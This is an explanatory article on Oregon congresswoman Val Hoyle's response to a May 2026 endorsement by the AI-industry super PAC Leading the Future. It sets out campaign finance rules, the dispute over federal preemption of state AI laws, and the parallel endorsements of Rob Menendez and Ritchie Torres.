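# Val Hoyle's reversal over Leading the Future's endorsement in May 2026

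## Leading the Future and the rules on outside campaign spending

On 8 May 2026 Leading the Future, a political committee funded by investors and executives in artificial intelligence, endorsed three Democrats in the US House of Representatives: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. The newsletter Transformer reported in *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* that Hoyle's office first said she had not sought the endorsement and stressed the need to regulate AI, then issued a series of revised statements accepting the support.

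### Founders and structure

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched in August 2025 with backing from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other early supporters were Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run the group. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was a digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm.

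Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat its success. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending freely on allies or possible allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and it helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic.

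Scholars of campaign finance disagree about what such spending achieves. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups were backing people who already agreed with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expected a wider effect, saying that lawmakers of every view will probably listen to an industry that has just spent heavily on an election, and may be afraid of angering it.

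The lead committee passes much of its money to affiliates split by party: Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republican ones. The tracking site Citation Needed notes that this lets a single network back friendly candidates in both parties. It also lets each affiliate tailor its ads to its own party. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two of these ads. Think Big's ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission's ad in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Gober ad never mentioned AI explicitly and alluded to it only in a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Viewers of either ad could easily miss that an AI fund was behind it.

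The network's fourth part is Build American AI, an advocacy nonprofit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its job as issue advertising to promote the industry's legislative programme in Congress and the states, with a budget of tens of millions of dollars for the first months. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors, though Leading the Future is known to be one of them. Build American AI also sends questionnaires to candidates, and Hoyle's campaign filled one out.

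A rival network has almost the same structure. Public First Action, a nonprofit that has received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, has ties to three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for candidates of both parties. The nonprofit favours stronger safeguards and wants states to keep their power to regulate AI.

### Announced totals and reported receipts

Published figures for Leading the Future's funds range from about $50 million to more than $140 million. They vary mostly because they mix amounts the group announces with amounts it reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

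The group announced $100 million at its launch, but NOTUS found that its filing for 2025 listed receipts of $50.3 million, nearly all from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The next filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers January to March 2026 and lists a single contribution of $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company, which the committee attributed equally to the firm's two founders. Bank interest added $225,222. Together the two filings come to about $75.5 million, which is the source of the "more than $75 million" in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) and similar reports.

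In April 2026, however, the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the roughly $65 million difference may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI or to state-level committees, whose receipts do not appear in the lead committee's federal reports. Nobody outside the network can tell how much each explains, so the group's own statement is the only source for the larger figure.

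Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the network had $49.6 million in cash at the start of 2026, while the lead committee's filing lists $39.3 million. Both figures are correct, because the first includes money that had already moved to the network's affiliates.

The network uses those transfers to turn donations into advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, the lead committee bought no election ads itself. It sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida, and it ended March with $51.1 million. In the second quarter, when it endorsed Hoyle, it sent the two affiliates another $10 million each and kept $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had just over $20 million left by the November election,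 Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

### The policy aim, and what preemption means

At its launch, Leading the Future said it would "oppose policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or hold back AI's benefits, as well as the supporters of such policies. Its language was softer in May 2026, when Vlasto told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the candidates the group backed would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI" that would create American jobs, win the race against China and protect children and other users.

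The network wants national AI rules that preempt state laws, meaning that a federal law or order would override them. An early ad against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Defenders of state laws answer that a gridlocked Congress is unlikely to act soon, and that states can write safeguards faster and fit them to local needs.

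"We support federal regulation" can mean quite different things in this dispute, because Congress has several ways to write a federal law:

- It can set a floor. Every company must meet the federal standard, and states may demand more. Colin Allred, a Democrat who ran for a House seat in Texas in 2026, proposed a federal framework that would leave state regulation standing.
- It can set a ceiling. The federal standard replaces state rules, and everything then depends on how strict that standard is. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in early 2026 is of this type, and it asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
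- It can stop the states and put little or nothing in the place of their laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1, as Transformer recounted in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

Later in 2025 the White House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and Leading the Future supported the attempt. The group says it opposes only state regulation and wants some federal safeguards. Its nonprofit arm has backed the White House framework. These positions place the network closest to favouring light federal rules that states could not exceed. But it has endorsed no particular bill, so it is unclear how strict the federal rules could be before it opposed them.

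On 15 April 2026, a coalition that included the Tech Oversight Project, Common Cause and Friends of the Earth urged five other House Democrats in a letter to disavow Leading the Future. Tech Oversight and its allies (2026) argued that voters want stronger guardrails on AI and that "LTF's political mission is to ensure that never happens." They said preemption would "strip away safeguards for children, creators, and consumers" and concentrate authority in President Trump's hands. The letter names no federal safeguard that Leading the Future has opposed, so the charge rests on the group's donors and its support for preemption. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* makes a related complaint about opponents of AI regulation in general, that they stalled on a federal framework while pressing for preemption. If so, calling for national rules can in practice amount to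 opposing any rules.

A Democrat who wants strict federal law in addition to state law and a super PAC that wants light federal law in place of state law can both truthfully call for a "federal framework."

### Endorsements, contributions and independent expenditures

Suppose a farmers' association announces that it supports a candidate named Lee. That is an endorsement. An endorsement involves no money, and Lee can welcome it, ignore it or reject it. If the association's chairman writes a cheque for $1,000 to Lee's campaign, that is a direct contribution. The campaign banks the money, reports it, decides how to spend it and can send it back. Federal law caps direct contributions, and the D.C. Circuit's *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* gives the limit for the 2016 cycle as $2,700 to any one candidate. If a super PAC with ties to the association buys $300,000 of television time to praise Lee,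 and Lee has no part in it, that is an independent expenditure, which has no cap.

Hoyle received an endorsement and independent expenditures, under two different names. Leading the Future endorsed her, and Think Big bought the ads.

For an independent expenditure, the committee's staff choose the candidate, message, audience and budget, and hire firms to make and place the ad. Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee whose spending on a race reaches $10,000 must report to the FEC by the end of the second day after the ad appears, according to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*. During the last 20 days, until the day before the vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the report is due by the end of the next day. Oregon held its primary on 19 May 2026, so the faster rule applied on 8 May, when Think Big disclosed $275,555 of spending for Hoyle.

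The FEC's *48-hour reports* lists the contents of such a filing: the name and address of the firm that received the money, the amount, the date the ad appeared, its purpose, the candidate it supports or opposes, and the committee's running total for the race. Someone at the committee must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent. The filing goes to the FEC, which makes it public. The committee does not have to tell the candidate, who may first hear of the ad from a reporter or a constituent.

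This disclosure is quick but can lack detail. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in an FEC complaint that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two Delaware corporations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), both corporations registered on the same day and give mail centres as their official locations. If the allegation is correct, the public can see that Think Big paid for an ad but not who made it.

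### Coordination and borrowed footage

An ad loses its independent status if the committee coordinates it with the campaign. The FEC's *Coordination* (2024), a chapter of federal regulations, sets a three-part test for this. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for the ad, the ad must have a certain kind of content, and the people involved must have behaved in a certain way. An ad that names a House candidate and runs in that candidate's district within 90 days of the primary satisfies the content part, so whether most super PAC ads count as coordinated depends on the conduct part.

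Any one of these is enough:

- The campaign asks for the ad, or agrees when the payer suggests it.
- The campaign takes a material part in decisions about the ad's content, audience, timing or outlet.
- The two sides hold a substantial discussion, in which the payer learns of campaign plans or needs that then shape the ad.
- A vendor or former staff member who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days carries such information to the payer or uses it in making the ad.

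An ad can count as coordinated even if the campaign and the outside group never reached an agreement. A coordinated ad is treated as an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC may not make. However, a committee may generally build an ad around information from a campaign's public website. The regulations also expressly exempt a campaign's replies to inquiries about legislative or policy positions from counting as coordination, as long as the replies do not discuss campaign plans, projects, activities or needs. This exemption would normally cover answers to an AI policy questionnaire such as the one from Build American AI, so Hoyle's campaign could answer it and Think Big could later advertise for her without breaking the rules.

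In recent years, the FEC has also begun letting candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing, which means sending paid workers to voters' doors. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) objects to that decision, which does not extend to television ads.

The rules are least clear on campaign footage. Campaigns often post silent clips of the candidate meeting workers or walking through a factory, known as b-roll, which outside groups use in their own ads. Under FEC rules, a group that pays to republish a campaign's material makes a contribution, with narrow exceptions, including one for a brief quotation that shows the candidate's position. Enforcement has been looser. *Super PACs Using Candidates' B-Roll Footage and the FEC's Own Message Cases* (2014), on the law blog Inside Political Law, traces a series of cases from 2010 onward in which groups used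 10 to 15 seconds of campaign footage in ads of about half a minute. Each time, three commissioners held that a group does not republish anything if it lays its own message over the pictures. Three votes can block a case because the six-seat FEC needs four to proceed. A *Statement of Reasons* by FEC commissioners Dickerson and Trainor describes the same dispute in later complaints about ads for several federal candidates, which used material from the candidates' public websites, YouTube pages and Flickr albums.

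Even when a group breaks the republication rule, the candidate has accepted a contribution under the regulations only if the campaign coordinated the ad. A candidate's own footage in a super PAC ad is therefore poor evidence that the campaign was involved in the ad.

These rules limit what a candidate can do about unwanted help. The super PAC pays the production firm and broadcaster directly for an independent expenditure, so the campaign has nothing to refund, and the candidate cannot veto the ad. When the Tech Oversight coalition asked Democrats to "refuse this support", they could do so only through a public statement. A candidate who makes one can still benefit from ads that have already run, but may lose future help. Leading the Future's network also spends against candidates, which gives an incumbent some reason to word the statement carefully.

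## Val Hoyle's record on AI and her 2026 primary

In May 2026 Val Hoyle was seeking a third term as the US representative for Oregon's 4th Congressional District. She says that her family relied on public assistance when she was a child, that she struggled with a learning disability at school, and that she was the first in her family to go to college. Before entering politics, she worked in the outdoor sports industry and ran the charity United Way of Lane County, according to *4th District Rep. Val Hoyle faces criticism on economy* (Hansen-White, 2026). She served in the Oregon House from 2009 to 2017, according to the profile site Prediction Edge. In 2019 she became the state's elected labor commissioner, heading the agency that enforces wage and workplace law, and she entered Congress in January 2023.

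Unions have backed Hoyle throughout her time in Congress. Maldonado (2026), in *Two Oregon Democrats are challenging U.S. Rep. Val Hoyle in May primary*, cites campaign finance data showing broad support from transport, retail, grocery and construction unions. When asked before the primary about her achievements, Hoyle listed new worker protections, tribal co-management of public lands and $31 million for infrastructure in the district.

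The 4th District runs along the coast from the Lincoln City area to the California border and inland to the Cascades. It includes the university towns of Eugene and Corvallis and the smaller city of Roseburg to the south. Transformer called it a safe Democratic seat, and the winner of the Democratic primary would probably win in November. Hoyle won the seat by close to eight percentage points in 2024, and she credited her past wins to the trust of Republicans and unaffiliated voters. Monique DeSpain, the Republican she beat that year, was running again.

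### The fight over preemption in the defence bill

Hoyle's harshest comments on AI before May 2026 were about the White House's attempt to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members often try to add unrelated measures to it. Hoyle called the attempt "outrageous", "government overreach" and a "Big Tech backroom deal".

She also signed a letter that sets out the case at more length, which the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) published on 26 November. About 80 House Democrats signed it, including Rob Menendez, whom Leading the Future later endorsed on the same day as Hoyle. They opposed the defence bill proposal and an executive order that President Trump was reportedly preparing. They understood that the order could create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and could withhold federal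 broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous.

The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, and the signatories objected that reviving it in a must-pass bill would avoid public debate. They also argued that states could act quickly and were closest to the people being harmed by deepfakes, scams and biased automated systems. They cited Utah, which passed an AI law in 2024 and updated it the next year to deal with mental health chatbots.

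Much of the letter's argument, however, depended on the lack of a strong federal law. The signatories objected to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place", and offered to work on "robust federal legislation". They praised SB 53, California's transparency and safety law for the largest AI companies, in part because it could later align with national standards. A signatory could therefore accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law without contradicting most of the letter. Preemption would be harder to reconcile with the claim that states are closest to the harm, because that claim doesn't depend on how strict the federal law is.

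Many House Democrats shared Hoyle's position. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed putting any preemption language in the defence bill. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that Republicans were still looking for another one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

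Hoyle's votes provide little further evidence of her position on AI. She voted against the final defence bill on 10 December 2025, but her office's *REP. Hoyle Statement on Voting Against Irresponsible Military Spending* (2025) cites its cost and the Pentagon's seven failed audits as her reasons, and does not mention AI. She had voted against an earlier version in September, and her office's *Rep. Hoyle Votes 'No' on More Unchecked Military Spending* (2025) describes her opposition to additional military spending as consistent since she came to Congress.

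In May 2025, the House voted on a large tax and spending package that included the ten-year moratorium. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* treats that vote as a test of each member's position on the issue. No Democrat voted for the bill, but Democrats opposed it for many other reasons, so the vote is weak evidence of what any of them thought about AI.

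In March 2026, after the White House published its framework for national AI legislation, five House Democrats introduced a bill to prohibit any federal preemption of state AI laws, Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported. Hoyle was not one of the five, all of whom had signed the November letter. The bill takes a firmer position than the letter because it would prohibit preemption no matter how good the federal rules are.

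### The bill on election deception

Hoyle's staff told Transformer that she had co-sponsored two bills against AI-generated election misinformation. One was the *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act*, which Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio introduced in June 2024 with 47 co-sponsors. The co-sponsors also included Ritchie Torres, the third Democrat Leading the Future endorsed in May 2026.

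The bill would have made it a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, to intentionally use AI to cheat people out of their vote, for instance by giving them false information about polling places, eligibility or a candidate's endorsements. Anyone who used AI commercially to imitate a candidate's image or voice, or to make material about how and when to vote, would have had to label the result as AI-generated. Developers would have had to provide a way to add the label and, where technically feasible, make it hard to remove.

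Its fifth section, which applied well beyond elections, would have barred developers and commercial users from offering, licensing or using an algorithm that was not "safe and effective". The bill defined an algorithm to include nearly any machine-learning system that creates content, ranks information or helps people make decisions. To meet the safety standard, a company would have had to take reasonable steps against harms identified in a pre-release assessment, consider keeping the product off the market, and reasonably conclude that using it was unlikely to cause substantial harm. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced these rules under its powers against unfair and deceptive business practices.

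Nothing in the bill overrode state law, so it would have set minimum federal requirements that states could exceed. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and never became law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct (*Securing Elections From AI Deception Act*, 2024).

Co-sponsoring a bill is easy, and many of the 47 may have signed on for the election provisions without thinking much about the fifth section. Hoyle added her name to both the letter and the bill, but colleagues led the work on them. This makes her a reliable supporter of AI regulation, though hardly one of its leaders in Congress.

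### How her positions compared with Leading the Future's

Hoyle and Leading the Future took opposite sides in the fight over the defence bill. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the group as the most prominent of several new super PACs that AI firms had launched to oppose state AI regulation and support pro-AI candidates. The group kept that position when its nonprofit arm backed the White House framework.

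Hoyle and Leading the Future were broadly closer on federal legislation. Hoyle and her co-signatories wrote that they strongly supported innovation, and they cited approving comments from OpenAI and Meta on California's SB 53. OpenAI, whose president is among Leading the Future's largest donors, had welcomed the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Both sides could therefore describe a national standard as their goal, but they would disagree over how strict it should be and whether Oregon could then go further.

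The election bill is harder to compare, because Leading the Future has not endorsed any specific bill. A ban on deceiving voters would place almost no burden on AI developers, and requiring labels on imitations of candidates would place a fairly small one. Leading the Future says it wants some federal safeguards, so it could accept both. It would probably find the duty of care harder to accept, because every developer would have to show that its product was safe to release. That requirement fits badly with the "minimally burdensome" standard in the White House framework.

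So on the issue that mattered most to Leading the Future, Hoyle was not one of the "kindred spirits" that Brian Roberts thought the AI committees were trying to elect. She could fit the group's aims only as a Democrat who wanted a federal law and might bargain over state laws to get it. Her record before May doesn't rule that out, but it gives little sign of it.

### The Democratic primary in early May

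Two Democrats were running against Hoyle. The more active was Melissa Bird, a 51-year-old from Corvallis with a doctorate in social work. She owned a small business that trained government bodies and nonprofits in leadership, and had earlier lobbied for Planned Parenthood in Utah. She is a descendant of the Shivwits Band of Paiutes. Her husband had lost his job at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in the Trump administration's cuts.

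Bird filed her candidacy in October 2025. KLCC's *4th District incumbent, Democrat Val Hoyle, faces new primary challenger from Corvallis* described her as another challenger on Hoyle's left. Boris Wiedenfeld-Needham, a Eugene wine shop owner, had joined the race before her but was out by spring. Justin Filip, a Green Party candidate, also criticised Hoyle for her votes to keep supplying arms to Israel.

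The other Democrat was Daniel Bahlen, a former behavioural health worker from Eugene who had run for the same seat in 2024 as a Libertarian. His priorities included housing and jobs for homeless people, disaster preparedness and student debt.

Bird and Hoyle agreed on many issues, including impeaching Trump, abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE, creating a legal pathway to citizenship and bringing in Medicare for All. But Bird argued that Hoyle was a professional politician who had lost touch with people struggling in the economy. She criticized Hoyle for taking money from corporate-funded political action committees and said her own campaign took no corporate money. Federal law bars corporations and unions from giving directly to candidates, but both can set up committees that do. Hoyle also benefited from union committees.

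Bird had also promised to do "everything I can" to fight data centres. Center for American Progress Action argues that the 2025 moratorium would have stopped local governments from restricting AI data centres. If so, Hoyle's position overlapped with Bird's, because her defence of state laws also protected the local powers that an opponent of data centres would want to use.

Hoyle had far more money than Bird or Bahlen. By 31 March 2026 she had raised nearly $1 million since the start of 2025 and had slightly more than $500,000 left, Maldonado reported. Bird had raised about $54,300 and had $2,500 left. Bahlen had reported nothing to the Federal Election Commission, which requires reports only from candidates who raise or spend more than $5,000. Transformer considered Hoyle the strong favourite.

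### What the endorsement could gain or cost her

The $275,555 that Think Big disclosed on 8 May was about five times what Bird had raised by the end of March and more than half of what Hoyle then had in the bank. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists no spending in the district by rival AI safety PACs.

Hoyle hardly needed the help to win the primary. Oregon had begun mailing ballots on 29 April, so some people may have voted before the ads reached them. The outside group's spending in May probably helped her more by letting her own campaign save money for the autumn race against DeSpain. Staying on good terms with the network could also keep it from running attack ads against her.

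However, the endorsement gave Bird a concrete example to support her main complaint. Think Big's spending was legally separate from the corporate PAC contributions she had criticised. But voters who already thought Hoyle was too close to corporate donors had little reason to care about the distinction, particularly when the donors were the technology investors whose "backroom deal" Hoyle had denounced six months earlier.

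The endorsement could also embarrass Hoyle with organised labour by making her look less dependable on AI regulation. Leading the Future favours light federal rules, whereas in March 2026 the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) urged House Democrats to oppose preemption and not to "capitulate to industry efforts to pass light-touch regulation" of AI. They also wanted workers to have a say in how companies develop and deploy AI. Hoyle was not a co-chair and did not sign their letter, but these were the concerns of her closest allies.

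Hoyle was in little immediate danger, because Bird had almost no money to tell voters about any of this. She took about 77% of the vote in early returns (Maldonado 2026, *Hoyle headed to rematch with GOP challenger DeSpain*).

DeSpain was better placed to use it. In April she had held a press conference in Springfield about Hoyle's violations of congressional stock-trading rules, and she had launched a website critical of Hoyle. Hoyle said that the violations arose when her husband switched retirement plans, that the couple had not influenced their financial adviser's decisions, and that she had paid the $200 penalty herself. The penalty was small, but DeSpain was already building her campaign around the charge that Hoyle was not open about money, and a confused response to the endorsement would give her another example.

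## The endorsement of Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres

Leading the Future gave the news of its three endorsements to Axios, which published it on 8 May 2026. The primaries were on 19 May for Hoyle, 2 June for Menendez and 23 June for Torres. In a statement, Josh Vlasto said the group was "proud to support these leaders" and wanted a coalition of federal and state policymakers "who believe in putting the politics and extremes aside".

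Vlasto did not mention any vote, bill or promise as a reason for endorsing any of the three. When Transformer asked why the group was supporting Hoyle in particular, Leading the Future declined to explain, and Vlasto gave the newsletter the same statement.

Axios noted that all three had called for AI regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. Their position is compatible with Leading the Future's call for a federal framework. But Hoyle and Menendez had also signed the November 2025 letter against preemption, which Vlasto's statement does not mention.

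### Think Big's spending on Hoyle

Think Big disclosed $275,555 of spending for Hoyle on the day of the announcement, and its total had reached $292,419 by the following week. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page of the newsletter's campaign finance tracker, shows the same figure on 1 December, so Think Big spent nothing more on her in the autumn race against DeSpain.

The money paid for digital advertising, text messages and a video, according to OPB's *AI, data centers take center stage in rematch* (2026), a report by Nathan Wilk of the Eugene radio station KLCC. One of Think Big's ads praised Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs" and included the claim that she "doesn't back down". Wieder quoted those words in *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report that News Times reprinted, as an example of text so generic that AI might have written it. The quoted words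 do not mention AI, and Wieder found that the OpenAI-linked and Anthropic-linked networks both mostly avoided the subject in their ads.

Leaving AI out made sense in a Democratic primary. Hoyle and Think Big held opposite positions on state AI laws, and one of her opponents was campaigning against data centres. An ad about AI, unlike one about drug prices and jobs, would have raised an issue on which many of the district's Democrats probably disagreed with the ad's funders.

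Wilk also reported that the video appeared to use publicly available clips, which Hoyle had uploaded to her website during her 2022 campaign. One would expect a production firm to use four-year-old clips if it had no help from the campaign and relied on what it could find online.

Hoyle accounted for a small share of Think Big's spending. According to Transformer's page, Think Big spent about $10.6 million supporting 16 Democrats in 2026, and spent less on only two of them than on Hoyle. It spent another $8.16 million opposing Alex Bores. Hoyle, Jeremy Moss of Michigan, Yvette Clarke of New York and Marilyn Strickland of Washington each got between $288,000 and $295,000 in support. These similar amounts suggest that Think Big had a standard budget for candidates it wanted to help modestly, and that it did not tailor its spending to Hoyle's race.

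Think Big had raised $25.03 million by mid-October, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future and the rest from Ron Conway. Vlasto, who had spoken for the endorsements, also signed Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), one of its June spending reports to the FEC.

### Rob Menendez

Menendez represents New Jersey's 8th District, a heavily Democratic seat in Hudson County that includes downtown Jersey City and several Hispanic-majority towns. He won it in 2022 with help from his father, Senator Bob Menendez, who later went to prison for corruption. That connection hurt him in the 2024 primary, when he beat Ravi Bhalla, then the mayor of Hoboken, by 52% to 38%. In 2025 Menendez joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has some jurisdiction over AI policy.

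Most of Menendez's work on AI concerns the electricity that data centres use. On 8 January 2026, he and Greg Casar of Texas introduced two bills. *Menendez, Casar Introduce Groundbreaking Legislation to Protect Americans* (Office of Rep. Rob Menendez, 2026) presents them as a response to rising energy costs and environmental damage. The *Preventing Rate Inflation in Consumer Energy Act* (2025), or PRICE Act, would make data centres generate their own electricity. It also has renewable energy targets, which Portuondo described as aggressive in *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use* (2026). The *Data Center Transparency Act* (2026) would require reports on data centres' electricity use and their effects on air and water quality.

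Menendez also worked with Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, on a milder bill about forecasting demand for power. It would direct the federal energy regulator to study forecasting methods with state utility commissions and recommend the best ones. A House subcommittee approved the bill, according to *Menendez and Balderson Applaud Advancement of Key Grid Reliability Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Rob Menendez.

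The PRICE Act would probably cost AI companies far more than a labelling or disclosure rule, because the largest AI models need enormous amounts of power. It might still trouble Leading the Future less than a state safety law would, because it is a federal bill that regulates buildings and their power supply, not AI models. The group has focused its campaign on state rules for AI developers, so a congressman could support strict rules for data centres and still help the group on preemption. Menendez's signature on the November letter is harder to reconcile with the group's aims than his energy bills are.

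Menendez's challenger was Mussab Ali, a progressive and former president of the Jersey City school board who had finished fourth in the city's 2025 mayoral election. Ali criticised Menendez's links to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee and to the AI and cryptocurrency industries. In March Menendez had said, "I don't need any of the outside groups to beat Mussab."

Think Big still reported spending $661,899 for Menendez in the week of 21 May, according to *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big* (Fox, New Jersey Globe, 2026). Citation Needed also counts about $662,000, while Transformer's page lists $638,280. Neither tracker explains the difference of about $24,000, which could come from a corrected filing or a missing entry. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent a further $263,000. Think Big alone spent nearly three times the $227,000 that Ali had raised for his whole campaign.

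Menendez was meanwhile running his own ad, which blamed AI for the cost of living. "High prices are no accident – it's AI data centers," he said, before moving on to chief executives and Trump's wars. Voters in Jersey City could therefore have seen him blame the AI industry for their electricity bills in the same weeks that they saw ads for him paid for by AI investors.

Menendez's representatives did not respond when Transformer asked about the endorsement, but his campaign manager, Ryan Eustace, replied to the New Jersey Globe after the spending became public. Eustace said that Menendez had promised to take on powerful AI corporations "and then did exactly that", and that he "has no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does". Eustace neither thanked Think Big nor rejected its help. He cited Menendez's record and the law, and both points were true whatever Think Big did next,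 so the campaign had no need to revise the statement.

Ali accused Menendez of "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out", and noted that donors such as Brockman and Andreessen had close ties to Trump's political operation. The point about the donors was fair, but Ali offered no evidence that Menendez had invited the ads, and doing so would have been illegal. "Dark money" also usually means spending by groups that hide their donors, while Think Big and Leading the Future both report theirs to the FEC.

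Menendez won by 69% to 31% with nearly all the votes counted. Fox (2026), in *Menendez beats Ali in NJ-8, boosting his political standing*, explains the margin mainly by local politics. Since 2024 Menendez had won over progressives such as Senator Andy Kim, while keeping the support of the party leaders who turn out large majorities in the county. Bhalla stayed neutral. Ali struggled to raise money or to win even the most progressive neighbourhoods. Fox thought the late AI and crypto spending lent "some credence" to Ali's argument, but the spending came when Ali had little money left to make that argument. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters did not mind who paid for the ads.

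### Ritchie Torres

Torres represents New York's 15th District, in the Bronx, one of the safest districts in the country for a Democrat. He sat on the New York City Council from 2013 and was elected to Congress in 2020. He won 76% of the vote in the 2024 general election. He serves on the House Financial Services Committee and co-founded the Congressional Crypto Caucus.

Torres had written AI legislation earlier than either Hoyle or Menendez. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, he introduced the AI Disclosure Act, which would have required a disclaimer on anything generative AI produced. Axios counted it among a wave of early attempts by Congress to regulate the technology. Nextgov's *New bill proposes warning labels to AI-generated material* (2023) quoted Torres as saying that AI could become "a weapon of mass disinformation, dislocation and destruction", but also that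 there was "danger in both under-regulating and over-regulating". He considered disclosure the simplest place to start. A year later he co-sponsored the election deception bill that Hoyle also supported.

Torres's more recent work is closer to what the industry wants. He is an original co-sponsor of the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026). French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill, which would set up "AI Innovation Labs" at financial regulators. In a statement published by the House Financial Services Committee, Torres said the labs would give regulators "a safe and structured way to engage with cutting-edge technologies" and that "innovation and oversight go hand in hand." The committee sent the bill to the full House on 24 June, the day after his primary.

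Torres has supported both a light disclosure rule and federal measures that encourage the use of AI. Of the three, he was closest to the "strong and smart" national framework that Vlasto described.

Torres's main opponent was Michael Blake, formerly a state legislator and vice chair of the Democratic National Committee. Jose Vega also ran. Blake campaigned on the cost of living and on Torres's firm support for Israel during the war in Gaza, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Ritchie Torres (D) defeated Michael Blake (D) and Jose Vega (D)*. AI was not a central issue. Torres led by a wide margin in the only public poll and won on 23 June.

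His office said the least about the endorsement. His spokesman, Benny Stanislawski, replied to Transformer but did not answer its specific questions about the group's support.

Torres had outside help from crypto groups as well as AI investors. Protect Progress, an affiliate of the crypto super PAC Fairshake, spent nearly $1.4 million on ads for him. Another crypto group, the Fellowship PAC, added $300,000 near the end of the race, according to The Intercept's *Trump-Loving Crypto Super PAC Finally Backs a Democrat*. Andreessen Horowitz has funded both Fairshake's network and Leading the Future. Citation Needed also lists $106,517 in direct contributions to Torres from Andreessen Horowitz, Union Square Ventures and Meta, or their executives.

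### Checking the figure for Torres

Citation Needed reports that Think Big spent $1,116,688 on Torres, which Transformer's page for the committee rounds to $1.12 million. Other pages of Transformer's tracker seem inconsistent with that total. The tracker showed $982,690 for his district in early June, and its page on New York's 25th District lists another $68,039 for Torres, who was not running there.

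The FEC filings explain most of this. On 10 June Think Big reported $41,594 for mail supporting Torres, which brought its running total for the 15th District to $1,024,284. The next day it reported another $68,039 for mail and text messages, again for Torres, but listed the district as the 25th. Transformer's tracker reproduced that entry. The two filings bring his total to $1,092,323, and the remaining $24,000 or so in the trackers' figures probably comes from later reports.

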